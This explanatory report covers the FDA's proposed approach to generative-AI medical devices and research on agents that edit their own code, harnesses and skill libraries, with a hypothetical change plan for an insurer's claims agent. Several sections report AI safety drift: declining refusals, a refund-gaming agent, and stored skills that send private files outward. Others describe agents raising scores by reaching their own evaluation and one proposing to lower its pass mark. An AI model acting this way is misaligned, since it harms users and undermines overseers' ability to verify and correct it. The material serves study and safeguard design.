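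There are few authorized devices to learn from. MedTech Dive reports that no device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), from the consultancy Innolitics, points to software from UpDoc that the FDA cleared in December 2025, but describes it as a conversational language model wrapped around a fixed clinical protocol. Two programs that draft chest X-ray reports received the FDA's breakthrough designation in 2026, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. That designation speeds up development and review but doesn't permit a company to sell the product.

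### Independence and consequences

The FDA suggests judging the risk of each function by how independently it acts and how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. Independence ranges from providing neutral information, such as a heart disease risk score, to providing information that directs someone to act, to acting under a clinician's supervision, to acting fully autonomously. Innolitics reports several of the agency's examples.

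| What the software does | Lower risk | Higher risk |
|---|---|---|
| Gives advice | Hydrocortisone for a poison ivy rash | Whether chest pain needs emergency care, or how to adjust long-acting insulin |
| Acts by itself | Prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Orders clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke |

Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, compares this grid with ISO 14971, the international standard on device risk, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. Less human oversight makes it more likely that an error will reach the patient. The comparison can be written as

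risk ≈ chance of a wrong output × chance that nobody stops it × harm if nobody does

The grid covers the last two terms. The chance of a wrong output has to be estimated by testing, and it can change with every update.

The FDA would judge how directive an output is by its substance, so adding "talk to your doctor" to a firm instruction would not make it less directive. It would also consider how a conversation might realistically develop. For example, the insulin assistant might begin by explaining what long-acting insulin does and end by telling the patient to take two more units. For software that decides when patients need urgent care, the FDA counts both missed emergencies and unnecessary referrals as errors, because sending everyone to the emergency department also does harm.

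Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) identifies three gaps in the FDA's grid. The grid doesn't help developers decide whether their software is a medical device, and the FDA doesn't set a level of evidence for each region or explain how the grid relates to the three legal classes of device. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), supports the two axes but wants objective criteria and worked examples. It fears that a small difference in how a company describes its device could lead to a much heavier burden, which would encourage companies to design around the grid's boundaries instead of the risks.

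The Chamber also objects to treating software as riskier just because patients use it. The objection is reasonable for a tool that prepares questions for a future appointment. It would not justify a lower risk rating for the insulin assistant, because users may act on its answer before anyone qualified has seen it. The Chamber itself distinguishes advice for a later visit from an immediate change of medication.

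### Testing a device as one would a doctor

The FDA is considering a "competency-based" assessment for generative devices, because nobody can list every question a patient might type. Examiners assess doctors in a similar way, by testing their knowledge and reasoning and then watching them work. The company would test the finished device as patients or clinicians will use it, since the same model can behave quite differently when the prompt changes.

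The assessment begins with benchmarking, which means large numbers of standard tests outside clinical care. Innolitics lists ten elements, from which a company would choose according to the device's purpose and risk:

- **Safety:** recognizing emergencies, staying within the device's permitted scope, and admitting uncertainty. Testers would try to manipulate the device into leaving its scope, but a device that refuses too much would also fail.
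- **Clinical proficiency:** medical knowledge, gathering information, calculating doses and other quantities, and communicating clearly.
- **Generalizability:** giving consistent answers when someone rephrases a question, and working equally well for different groups of patients.
- **Agentic competence:** planning within safe limits, noticing when a tool has failed, and stopping for a human before an irreversible action.

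Clinical confirmation comes next, because good benchmark results may not carry over to a clinic. The company might run the device on data from past patients, or use shadow deployment, in which the device runs during real care but clinicians don't see its output. It might also have actors play patients, ask clinicians to judge the device's work on real cases, or run a prospective study, which follows new patients. The FDA does not expect every device to need a prospective study.

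People who score the tests should be independent of both the device maker and the model's developer. The FDA would allow a language model to act as a judge if it were also independent of both. The agency also warns about public benchmarks, whose questions may already be in a model's training data.

The comparison with doctors is limited. An examiner can usually assume that a doctor who solves a hard case can solve a simple one, and that the same doctor will still be practicing next month. But a language model may fail when a patient rephrases an easy question, and its developer may replace it overnight. The FDA's test of rephrased questions addresses the first problem, but a single assessment before sale can't account for a later replacement.

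The U.S. Chamber of Commerce dislikes the word "competency" because it suggests a general, human-like ability, and wants companies to test specific tasks instead. Its own examples, such as gathering relevant information and recognizing when a patient needs urgent care, are close to the FDA's list, so the two may disagree little in practice. Lenz thinks benchmarking and confirmation are essentially the verification and validation that device makers already do, and doubts that the new names will add clarity.

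### How good an answer has to be

Lenz's more serious objection concerns acceptance criteria. A maker normally derives them from design inputs, the written requirements for the device. For the intensive-care alarm, a requirement might be to catch 90% of emergencies. The insulin assistant must handle questions its designers never thought of, and different answers to the same question may both be good. Lenz criticizes the FDA for not discussing how a maker should write requirements for such a device, and argues that this question should come before questions about risk and assessment.

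The FDA suggests a standard of comparison for cases with no single correct answer. According to Innolitics, this could be the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians or the performance of a median clinician. Digital Health Insights questions how such a standard would fit with legal liability and whether it would reassure patients. An assistant could also match the median clinician on average and still occasionally recommend a fatal dose, so the standard would do little to detect rare, dangerous mistakes.

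Showing that such mistakes are rare takes a lot of testing. If 300 independent test conversations produce no dangerous answers, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that it is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 conversations with no dangerous answers. The FDA acknowledges that its proposed clinical studies might not have the usual statistical power and asks how large they should be. A scoring guide makes the answers comparable, but someone still has to decide what rate of dangerous answers patients should accept.

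### Less certainty before sale, more monitoring afterwards

Since no test before sale can cover everything such a device might do, the FDA asks whether it should "accept greater premarket uncertainty" about benefits and risks in return for stronger monitoring. The maker could repeat the benchmarks periodically, have independent clinicians review a sample of real outputs, and watch for declining performance. The FDA also asks whether other AI systems could do some of the monitoring, though it recognizes that someone would have to evaluate those systems too.

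Innolitics strongly favours the exchange. It argues that a study before sale tests only one version of the software on one group of patients, while monitoring can reveal failures that nobody predicted. Requiring less evidence at the start would also help small companies that have no revenue yet. The firm proposed this exchange to the FDA in 2024 and makes its money by helping companies through FDA review, but the argument doesn't depend on who makes it. However, monitoring finds many failures only after they have affected patients. That may be tolerable for a tool that drafts text for a radiologist to check, but much less so for software that orders stroke treatment.

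Lenz doubts the FDA will go through with it. Earlier guidance already allows the agency to leave some questions about effectiveness until after authorization, but in her firm's experience it has been reluctant to do so. But the FDA did something similar with Fibresolve, authorizing the software on weak evidence and requiring a study on modern scans afterwards.

The exchange also requires monitoring that companies can't neglect without being noticed. In response to an earlier FDA request about AI devices, the trade group AdvaMed opposed new prescriptive monitoring rules and recommended relying on existing quality requirements, according to MedTech Dive. If the FDA accepted weaker evidence before sale and also followed that recommendation, patients would have less protection both before and after a device is sold.

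### What the FDA asks about change plans

Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists three sources of change that the FDA discusses: updates or retraining by the device maker, ongoing evolution of the model, and updates by an outside model developer. The FDA is considering several levels of oversight. Some changes might only need a record in the maker's quality system, while others would need authorization before release. The agency suggests change plans as one possible way to handle certain anticipated changes, and asks which changes makers could manage entirely within their quality systems.

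The paper also suggests using the original competency assessment as a baseline. After changing a prompt, a guardrail or the model, the maker would rerun the same benchmarks and check for a loss of safety or effectiveness. Under the existing guidance, the maker instead names each change and gives it its own test. A common set of tests could catch harm from a change nobody had named, which would be useful because, as Hall Render notes, changes to generative devices may be hard to specify fully in advance.

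But benchmarks detect only the harms they test for. If a new prompt leads the insulin assistant to also advise on blood pressure drugs, a good score on insulin questions doesn't show whether that advice is safe. Developers who take the same test after every change may also end up fitting the device to the test, as in the simulations by Feng and colleagues. Since section 515C authorizes plans for "planned changes", the FDA might need new legal powers to accept a set of tests without a list of changes.

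### What the FDA asks about agents

Some tasks agents do in health care, such as scheduling appointments or writing notes, may fall outside the FDA's authority. An agent may count as a medical device if it controls another device or takes clinically significant action.

For those agents, the FDA asks whether autonomous action over many steps, tool use and fewer chances for human review call for extra evaluation or oversight. According to Hall Render, the agency also asks how these features and chains of related actions should affect acceptance criteria. Chains matter because small error rates accumulate. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, with independent errors, completes a 20-step task without a mistake only about 82% of the time. Covington notes that the FDA does not propose a separate regulatory framework for agents.

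These questions are mostly about what an agent does during a task. A self-edit also changes what the agent will do in later tasks, and it doesn't fit neatly into any of the three origins of change. The device maker did not make the update, no supplier altered the model, and the model itself may not have changed, though the FDA could read "ongoing evolution" broadly enough to include self-edits. The proposed checkpoint before irreversible actions might also miss a self-edit, because an agent that overwrites a skill can usually restore the old file. The edit therefore seems reversible, even though restoring the file can't reverse a wrong dose that a patient has already taken.

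### When a supplier changes the model

Many generative devices will run on a foundation model, a general-purpose model that another company develops and often hosts on its own computers. If the insulin assistant uses such a model, the supplier may update the model to improve how it writes code and unintentionally change how it answers questions about insulin. The device maker would not have planned this change and may not know about it. The FDA had already listed foundation models outside the manufacturer's control as a challenge for regulating these devices in earlier slides.

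The device maker remains responsible for showing that the finished product is safe and effective. The FDA asks how makers can detect and respond to updates that a supplier makes to the underlying model, for example through contracts and technical controls. A contract might require the supplier to give notice of updates, or let the maker stay on a fixed version while it tests the new one. A maker with that control could include the switch to a new model in its change plan and release it only after it passed testing. Without that control, patients may be using the new version before the maker has tested it.

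Frequent testing is a weaker safeguard. Innolitics says it asked the FDA in 2024 whether running a performance test every night would be enough to catch an unannounced change to a cloud model. Nightly tests would probably reveal a broad decline quickly. But if the new model had a fault that affected 1 conversation in 1,000, a random set of 500 test conversations would have only about a 39% chance of including the fault.

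The FDA also raises the idea of voluntary Foundation Model Device Master Files, in which a model developer would give the agency confidential information about its model, such as its design, training data sources, known failures, results for different patient groups and any commitment to announce updates. Device makers could refer to the file in their own submissions with the developer's permission. The file would not authorize the model for any medical use.

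Such files could save many companies from asking the same supplier for the same information, and the FDA could review that information more consistently. But the device maker might never see the file, and would then have to assess its product's risks without knowing about failures that both the supplier and the FDA knew about. A file also doesn't prevent changes to the model it describes, so the commitment to announce updates may be its most useful part. The FDA recognizes that developers have little incentive to disclose this information. Innolitics thinks some might do so to attract medical customers, which is plausible, though health care may be too small a part of a large developer's business to justify the effort.

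### The responses and the FDA's next step

The FDA received more than 500 comments with widely varying advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that commenters included patients, health care providers and device companies. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which also commented, represents both device makers and foundation model providers, whose interests may conflict over how much a supplier should disclose.

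Industry and clinicians had already disagreed after an FDA advisory meeting in November 2024. Al-Faruque (2025) reported in *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* that AdvaMed thought the agency's existing powers were enough for generative AI, while the American College of Radiology wanted it to update its routes to market. Lawyers and consultants now disagree about the new proposals. Lenz believes the testing before sale fits within existing processes and only the monitoring may need new powers, but according to the Mondaq article on the paper's terminology, the approach as a whole would almost certainly need a change in the statute.

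Rick Abramson, director of the FDA's Digital Health Center of Excellence, told the news outlet STAT that the goal is "formal policy guidance", both on generative AI in general and on narrower subjects, according to Mondaq. The FDA has not committed to a date. The first change plans appeared as early as 2020, according to Covington, years before the guidance on them. The FDA may again settle some questions device by device before it publishes general rules.

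## How agents rewrite their own skills, and what the edits do

Most detailed accounts of agents that edit themselves concern agents that write software, because a program either passes its tests or doesn't. There is little comparable evidence from medicine. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes clinical agents that improve through their own experience as a goal not yet reached. The software experiments still give a good idea of the changes a regulator would have to approve in advance.

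### An agent that rewrites its own code

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, started with a simple coding agent and let it rewrite its own program. The language model stayed the same throughout. The code around it gave the agent two tools, a command line and a file editor, and the editor was crude: it could only display or overwrite an entire file. One cycle of self-editing works like this:

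1. The system picks an agent from an archive, which at first holds only the original. It favours agents with high scores and few working descendants.
2. A second language model reads the record of a task the agent failed and proposes one general improvement, written like a feature request to a software engineer.
3. The agent carries out the request in its own code. Among the edits that agents made in this way was an editor that could show selected lines and replace a single passage.
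4. The new agent attempts 10 coding tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the strongest agents go on to a larger set.
5. Software adds the new agent to the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent. The system can then pick it for the next edit.

No person approves individual edits, although the researchers monitored the changes and kept the agents in an isolated environment.

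The researchers ran 80 cycles on each of two benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified contains real faults from open-source Python projects, and Polyglot contains programming exercises in several languages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, made all the edits and attempted the SWE-bench tasks. OpenAI's o3-mini attempted the Polyglot tasks.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (subset) |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
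| Full system, best agent | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The original agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| The system always edits the highest-scoring agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The system always edits the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

In the third row, an editor that never improved still added 19 points on SWE-bench, so much of the gain did not depend on agents becoming better at editing themselves. The archive mattered more, because without it the system had to build on its latest edit, however bad, and made almost no progress.

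The best agent scored 38.0% on the tasks that had helped to select it, but 30.7% on the complete Polyglot benchmark. The original agent scored about 14% on both, so those tasks were not simply easier. The model that diagnosed failures also had access to the tests for the failed task, but Zhang and colleagues inspected the edits and found no sign that agents had memorized answers.

Many edits seriously damaged the agents. In the SWE-bench run, only 51.3% of the new agents could still edit code, and the system discarded the rest. This is tolerable in a laboratory, where a broken agent wastes only computing time. One run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000.

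### A stricter rule for accepting edits

*Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a more cautious procedure for changing an agent's harness, which is everything around the model that turns it into an agent, including its instructions, tools and control code. The model that works in the harness also proposes the changes to it.

On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, an agent using the model MiniMax M2.5 often kept calling tools without finishing its work. Software grouped the failures by cause and showed the groups to the model, which proposed several small edits. One edit turned on a limit that the original harness had left off. After 50 tool messages, the agent would receive an instruction to stop repeating itself, choose the smallest remaining step and run one check.

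The system then tested each proposed edit on the set of tasks that had supplied the failures and on a second set that the model never saw, normally with two attempts at each task. It accepted an edit only if the number of passes rose in at least one set and fell in neither. It merged the accepted edits into the harness and started the next round from that version.

The final harness contained three edits for MiniMax M2.5 and four for Qwen3.5 on this benchmark. Results improved for all three models on all three benchmarks, including AppWorld, whose tasks span several simulated apps.

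| Model | Terminal-Bench 2.0 (64 tasks) | SWE-bench Verified (100 tasks) | AppWorld (180 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 42.2% → 53.9% | 46.0% → 52.5% | 48.6% → 58.9% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 18.0% → 36.7% | 19.5% → 41.5% | 22.5% → 52.2% |
| GLM-5 | 46.1% → 57.0% | 52.0% → 55.5% | 44.4% → 85.0% |

This is good evidence that an agent can improve its own harness. But both this experiment and the previous one began with a deliberately simple agent, so some of the gains came from features a human engineer would probably have included from the start.

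The acceptance rule also compares pass counts without allowing for chance, so it can accept edits that do nothing. If chance raises each set's score as often as it lowers it, and exact ties aren't very common, such an edit will pass about a quarter to a third of the time. The rule uses the second set to choose which edits to keep, so scores on that set aren't an independent final test. For GLM-5 on SWE-bench, the score on that set rose from 48.5% to 50.0%, or one more success in 66 attempts. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues think edits with higher stakes would need a stricter test.

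### An agent that keeps a library of skills

Other agents add skills to a library instead of changing their code. In *Skill-V* (2026), a failed task suggests that the library lacks a useful strategy, so the agent writes a new skill, which it can use immediately. Revisions to existing skills must pass a validation test and preserve the constraints that define the skill's purpose. New skills therefore get less checking before use than revised ones, whereas the FDA is usually most cautious about new functions.

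Library systems differ in how much they test skills. *SKILLFOUNDRY* (2026) describes one that adds a skill only after checking that it runs as specified, works with the surrounding infrastructure where necessary, and can handle artificial data when real data are unavailable. *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (2026) reports that some systems can also undo a failed change, and warns that passing tests may only show that a skill doesn't fail immediately.

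A skill can pass a test of whether it does its job and still be unsafe. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a programmer who asks an agent to write a small program that sends local settings files to a team server, and to save this as the standard procedure. The agent stores the procedure as a skill. Many tasks later, in a new session, someone asks only for the standard setup on a new copy of the project. The agent loads the skill and sets up a program that sends a private settings file to an outside address. Without the skill, it would have carried out the same request safely.

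### Skills written by agents and by people

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 87 tasks in eight fields, with and without skills written by people. Across 18 combinations of model and harness, the human-written skills raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. In three of the combinations, agents were also tested with skills they wrote themselves before solving each task. Their success rates were then 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than with no skills, while human-written skills added 18.2 to 24.8 points in the same combinations. Some agents never found the skills they had written, some put so much effort into writing them that they had too little left for the task, and some followed instructions that were wrong but confidently worded.

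The gap is probably smaller in ordinary use. Li and colleagues rejected candidate tasks for the benchmark if the conditions showed no measurable difference, which tends to exaggerate the benefit of skills. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, reports a penalty of only 1.3 points for agent-written skills in an earlier version of the benchmark. The human-written skills in such comparisons may also be unusually good. *SkillLearnBench* (2026), for example, refined its human-written skills and removed those of little use before testing agents against them.

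Agents do better when they test and revise the skills they write. *Skill∞* (2026) tests an automatic method of improving skills on 83 SkillsBench tasks. The agent solved 60.7% of tasks with the improved skills, 56.4% with human-written skills, 45.5% with no skills and 42.9% with skills it had written without the method. The lead over human-written skills amounts to fewer than four tasks. The improved skills did far better than the human-written ones in mathematics (92.0% against 40.0%, on five tasks) but worse in finance (26.7% against 37.8%) and cybersecurity (51.4% against 68.6%).

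In *MUSE-Autoskill* (2026), agents did better with their own skills than with none, but not as well as with human-written ones. In the investment tasks of *FinSkillBench* (2026), agents loaded their own skills in 97.7% of attempts, excluding one model, but rarely became more accurate. Overall, these results suggest that testing a skill matters more than whether a person or an agent wrote it.

### Safety can decline while performance improves

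All these scores measure whether an agent completes its task. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) examines its safety. A coding agent worked on SWE-bench tasks for three rounds and wrote down the strategies it learned. It refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code before this and 54.4% with its notes available, and the share of harmful requests it carried out rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The underlying model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, had not changed. Because the study compared an agent that had notes with one that had none, the result doesn't separate the effect of the notes' content from the effect of giving the model more text to read.

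Reminding the agent to treat the notes as reference and decide independently raised its refusal rate to 66.9%, but the agent was still much less cautious than it had been at the start.

Shao and colleagues also used software to optimize an agent's workflow for ordinary coding exercises over 20 rounds. The share of harmful requests that the agent refused fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The final workflow produced three answers and selected the best, favouring detailed ones. For a harmful request, the most detailed answer could also be the most dangerous. A reviewer might easily have approved this workflow because it looked innocuous.

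Reusing a tool in a new setting also caused problems. One agent wrote a tool that removed names, phone numbers and other listed details from customer records, then used it on medical records. The tool left in ages and postal codes, which can help someone identify a patient. In 25 pairs of tasks designed to expose such problems, a language model judged an average of 65.5% of agents' second tasks unsafe.

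Safety declined at different speeds in these experiments. A simulated customer service agent behaved steadily until round 60 of 100, then suddenly got worse. It had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and concluded that refunds earn high ratings. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), agents became more likely to carry out harmful requests early on and did not recover, even though they had learned only from harmless tasks. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a gradual decline, in which a loss of 1% per generation adds up to 40% after 50 generations, but this figure was calculated, not measured. A monitor designed to detect slow drift might not catch a sudden change in time.

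### When a harmful task becomes a skill

Mao and colleagues tested how often an unsafe skill, like the one for settings files, causes harm later. They ran 21 combinations of four agents and six methods of updating skills, all with the model MiniMax M2.7. Each agent worked through 25 series of tasks. A series had nine harmful and nine related harmless tasks, with a skill update after every three, followed by three harmless tasks in a new session. Only the skill library carried over between tasks, so any lasting change in behaviour had to come from it.

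All 21 combinations produced unsafe skills. In 19, the agent later loaded an unsafe skill, and in 15 it caused harm during the benign tasks at the end. Updating skills also made agents more useful in 15 of the 21 combinations, so a maker that looked only at success rates would often have approved the updates.

Replacing the harmful tasks with harmless ones cut average harm in the new session from 13.1% to 1.5%. This result can be consistent with the finding that harmless experience can reduce safety, because the two studies measured different things. An agent may become more willing to obey a harmful request without becoming likely to do harm when the request is innocent. The 1.5% figure may not hold everywhere, because a separate test of two combinations found 16.0% harm with no harmful tasks and 35.3% after three harmful tasks.

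The rates don't measure how often this would happen in normal use, because the researchers wrote half of the learning tasks as attacks and chose types of attack that had already worked in trials. A company whose users are mostly honest would presumably see far less harm, though a single bad request could still leave behind a harmful skill.

Mao and colleagues also tested a safeguard in which one model checks each new skill for risk and another may delete or narrow the unsafe parts, but not add text. The safeguard also favours low-risk skills when the agent looks for one, and retires skills that repeatedly cause harm. With two update methods on one agent, it reduced harm in the new session from 21.3% to 4.0%, but also reduced task completion from 53.3% to 40.7%. A gentler version left harm at 5.3% and completion at 52.0%. Using similar controls to judge skills only by their usefulness reduced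 harm to 8.0% and raised completion to 72.0%, so discarding poor skills can improve safety as well as performance.

### The number and reach of the edits

Agents edit themselves much faster than makers update medical devices. The Darwin Gödel Machine produced 80 new agents in about two weeks, while the updated devices that Wu and colleagues studied had typically gone more than a year before an update. Mao and colleagues tested skill libraries that were updated six times over 18 tasks. Live-SWE-Agent, one of the systems covered in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), changes its own tools while it works. Far fewer edits may need to reach users, since the final harness for MiniMax M2.5 on the command-line tasks contained only three edits.

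People can predict which part of an agent an edit will change more easily than they can predict the edit's content. Self-Harness listed in advance the parts the agent could change, such as its instructions, its methods of checking work and its limits on tool use. The edits stayed within those parts, but their content depended on the model. On the command-line tasks, MiniMax M2.5 gained a limit on unproductive tool use, Qwen3.5 gained a check for missing software, and GLM-5 gained instructions to preserve its settings between commands.

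The Darwin Gödel Machine could change any of the agent's own code. Zhang, Hu and colleagues found that even when the goal was known, different ways of building the same feature could produce very different scores. They did not let agents change the procedure for choosing which agent to edit next. Some later systems are less restricted. Agents in a system called Hyperagents can also edit the procedure by which they modify themselves, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026).

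An edit can affect tasks very different from the one that prompted it. The best agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9% on Polyglot, up from 14.2% for the original agent and close to the score of the agent developed on Polyglot. When the researchers replaced its model with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its edits still raised its SWE-bench score from 19.0% to 59.5%. But the Polyglot agent's edits added only 1.3 points when it used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so a maker that changes the model can't assume that old edits will help as much.

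A skill usually affects fewer tasks than a change to the harness, because it affects only the tasks for which the agent loads it. One update method that Mao and colleagues tested wrote unsafe skills for the agent OpenClaw. These skills were broad enough to affect many tasks, but the agent never loaded them in the new session, so they did no harm there. To judge which tasks a skill will affect, a maker would therefore need to know when the agent will load it as well as what it contains.

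An agent with access to its own evaluation may be able to raise its score without improving, so *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026) recommends always keeping the evaluation beyond the agent's reach.

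## A change plan written for a skill-writing agent

Writing a change plan is a practical way to find out whether one can govern self-edits. The hypothetical plan below covers an agent that an insurer uses to handle emails about car and home claims. The agent reads each email and its attachments, finds the claim file, asks the customer for missing documents and passes the claim to an employee, who decides whether to pay. It has 40 skills and proposes 30 edits to them a week, or about 1,560 a year. Its tools let it read incoming mail and claim files, add notes to a file and send email.

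The FDA has no authority over insurance emails, so a risk committee at the insurer takes its place. The committee approves the agent and the plan together, and only the committee may change the plan.

### The draft plan

The Description of Modifications lists three kinds of change, each with its own test.

| Planned change | Limits | Test for this change |
|---|---|---|
| Read a new layout of a form the agent already handles | Same type of form, same information | At least 95% of entries correct on 100 forms with the new layout |
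| Repair a reference to a template, folder or queue that the insurer has renamed | The new name must refer to the same thing | Same results as before on 50 stored emails |
| Reword an instruction to correct a recorded mistake | No change to deadlines, amounts, or which claims go to an employee | The mistake no longer occurs on 30 similar emails |

Everything else stays fixed, including the language model, the tools, the conditions under which the agent loads each skill, and the software that tests and releases edits.

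The Modification Protocol has the same four components as an FDA plan, with editing in place of retraining:

1. **Data.** Each week, claims staff draw 500 closed emails at random and record what the agent should have done with each. The agent has no access to these test tasks.
2. **Editing.** The agent writes its edits in a separate copy of the skill library. It states which mistake or change prompted each edit and which planned change the edit belongs to. An employee confirms the classification, which means reading about six edits per working day.
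3. **Testing.** Each edit must pass its own test. Software then combines the successful edits and tries the new library on the week's 500 tasks. The original agent succeeded on 90% of such tasks, and the new library must succeed on at least 445 of them, or 89%. It must also take no harmful action on 300 emails that staff wrote to provoke one, such as a request for another customer's file.
4. **Release.** If the library passes, software installs it on Monday and tells the claims staff what has changed. The insurer keeps the old version so that staff can restore it. If the library fails, the insurer records the failure and goes on using the current version.

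Because an employee reviews every edit, the FDA would call these changes manual, even though the agent writes them.

The Impact Assessment compares the benefits of faster replies and fewer misread forms with three main risks. The agent might record a wrong amount, send private information to the wrong person, or delay a claim because it misunderstood the customer. Employees would probably notice a wrong amount but might never hear about a delay, so the insurer measures success separately for customers who write in a second language. Twelve of the 40 skills use the output of the form-reading skill, so an edit to that skill could harm the others. Several individually harmless rewordings might together make the agent ask for more documents than it needs, so staff compare the number of requests per claim with the original agent's.

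### Four proposed edits

| Proposed edit | Verdict under the draft |
|---|---|
| Support for a new form layout | Release if it passes the tests |
| A new skill that uses permitted tools | Not listed, so the committee must decide |
| A skill that needs a new payment tool | Needs a new approval of the agent |
| A change to the acceptance test | The agent may not make it |

The agent makes the first edit after a chain of garages redesigns its repair estimates. It changes its form-reading skill to look for the total in a different place, which is a change the plan describes. If the new estimate also had a field for whether the driver had been drinking, and the edited skill recorded the answer, the edit would fall outside the plan because the agent would be collecting a new kind of information.

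Next, the agent writes a skill for asking witnesses for statements. The skill needs only the claim file and email, which the agent already uses. A minor unlisted change might still go ahead, but this one isn't minor. The agent has only written to customers until now, and the skill would send details of an accident to strangers, whom nobody considered when the committee approved the agent.

The payment skill would let the agent settle small claims by itself. An employee currently decides whether to pay, so the edit changes the agent's purpose as well as its tools. No score on the existing tests could justify releasing it, because they measure whether the agent asks for the right documents, not whether it can tell if a claim is genuine. The committee would need new evidence about the agent's payment decisions.

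In the last edit, the agent proposes lowering the pass mark from 445 to 440. It might have a good reason. For example, if the insurer has shortened its deadline for reporting a theft but the answers to some test emails still use the old one, the agent would lose marks for correct replies. It may report the problem, but the release software rejects any edit to the test, so the committee has to correct the answers and approve the amended plan.

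### What 500 test tasks can show

The pass mark of 445 looks strict, but 500 tasks are too few to support it. If the tasks are independent and the agent succeeds on 90% of them, the 95% interval for its measured success rate is about

±1.96 × √(0.90 × 0.10 ÷ 500) ≈ ±2.6 percentage points

The rule can easily miss a one-point loss. A new library that succeeds on 89% of all emails would pass slightly more than half the time, and one that succeeds on 88% would pass about a quarter of the time. The rule would also reject about one in five libraries that are just as good as the original.

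Comparing two versions on separate sets of 500 tasks would be even less precise, because both scores vary by chance. The insurer would need about 14,700 tasks for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-point loss that way.

Paired tests need far fewer. The insurer runs both versions on the same emails and looks only at those where one version succeeds and the other fails. Akhtyamov (2026), in *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface*, uses a test of this kind to judge an agent's edits. With *n* tasks, of which the new version gains some and loses others,

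change in success = (gains − losses) ÷ n

standard error ≈ √(gains + losses − (gains − losses)² ÷ n) ÷ n

Suppose the new library fails on 10 of the 500 emails that the current one gets right and succeeds on 5 that the current one gets wrong. The measured change is −1 point, with a 95% interval from −2.5 to +0.5. Testing the libraries on separate sets of emails would have given a margin of about ±3.7 points, so pairing helps a lot, but the insurer still can't be sure that anything has got worse. If an edit changes the result on 3% of tasks, the insurer would need about 2,350 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-point loss.

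The insurer could collect 2,500 tasks without extra labelling by releasing a new library every five weeks instead of every week. Even that may not be enough, because five weeks of edits will change more results than one week's, and a language model may handle the same email differently on two occasions. If chance alone changed the result on a further 4% of tasks, the insurer would need about 5,500.

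The insurer cannot test every edit separately on fresh tasks, because thirty edits a week at 500 tasks each would require 15,000 labelled emails a week, or 1,250 hours of work at five minutes an email. It therefore has to test edits in batches, where a good edit can hide the harm from a bad one.

The corrected plan should have the insurer release new libraries less often and run each one on the same tasks as the current and original libraries. In the comparison with the current library, the lower end of the paired interval should be above −1 point. The comparison with the original guards against small losses adding up over several releases.

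### Published proposals for self-editing agents

Zhu and colleagues' July 2026 survey of clinical agents, which draws on more than 300 studies, calls the FDA's change plan the "regulatory hinge" for every stage from ordinary fine-tuning to self-evolution. They give it this role because a one-time approval doesn't suit a product that keeps changing.

The safeguards in the survey would make up much of a Modification Protocol. Every change to the agent's code would have to pass a frozen set of tests before release. Formal checks would enforce rules such as never removing a finding from a report without a stated reason. Developers would choose a set of rare cases before self-editing began and keep it fixed, because an agent can get worse at handling rare diseases while its average score holds steady. Self-editing would pause if the agent's patients came to differ too much from a reference group.

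Zhu and colleagues also argue that medicine offers many ways to check an agent's work. Software can check immediately whether the tumour size in a report matches the outline on the scan, and a pathologist's findings may confirm or refute the diagnosis weeks later. But they warn that an agent can satisfy automatic checks without helping patients. It could fill every field of a report with empty phrases, or understate tumour sizes so that successive scans appear consistent.

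The survey says much less about the Description of Modifications. Its regulatory section says that a maker can specify beforehand how a model may update, but it doesn't explain how a maker would specify tools or procedures that an agent has yet to invent. Zhu and colleagues correctly identify the American rule that matters most, but they don't show that a self-evolving agent could comply with it.

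Akhtyamov goes further and sets out a design that resembles a change control plan, for software that screens people and companies in a lender's credit process. The model stays fixed, and the agent may change only its harness. In the experiment, the software decided whether to flag a case for review based on the type of name match and the size of an ownership stake. Partway through, the authorities reinterpreted the rule, and the software began to flag too many cases. It could then adjust a threshold, change which name matches counted, or switch to another way of calculating the stake.

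When tested on past cases, an edit had to show an improvement whose 95% interval was entirely above zero, and it could make the software get wrong no more than 0.5% of the cases it had been getting right. Akhtyamov ran each variant 90 times.

| Rule for accepting edits | Proposed | Accepted | Harmful edits accepted | Runs that ended by missing over 10% of cases that needed a flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
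| Both tests, with up-to-date answers | 7,449 | 144 | 0 | 0 |
| Fewer visible errors | 5,353 | 550 | 309 | 49 |
| Both tests, with outdated answers | 8,490 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

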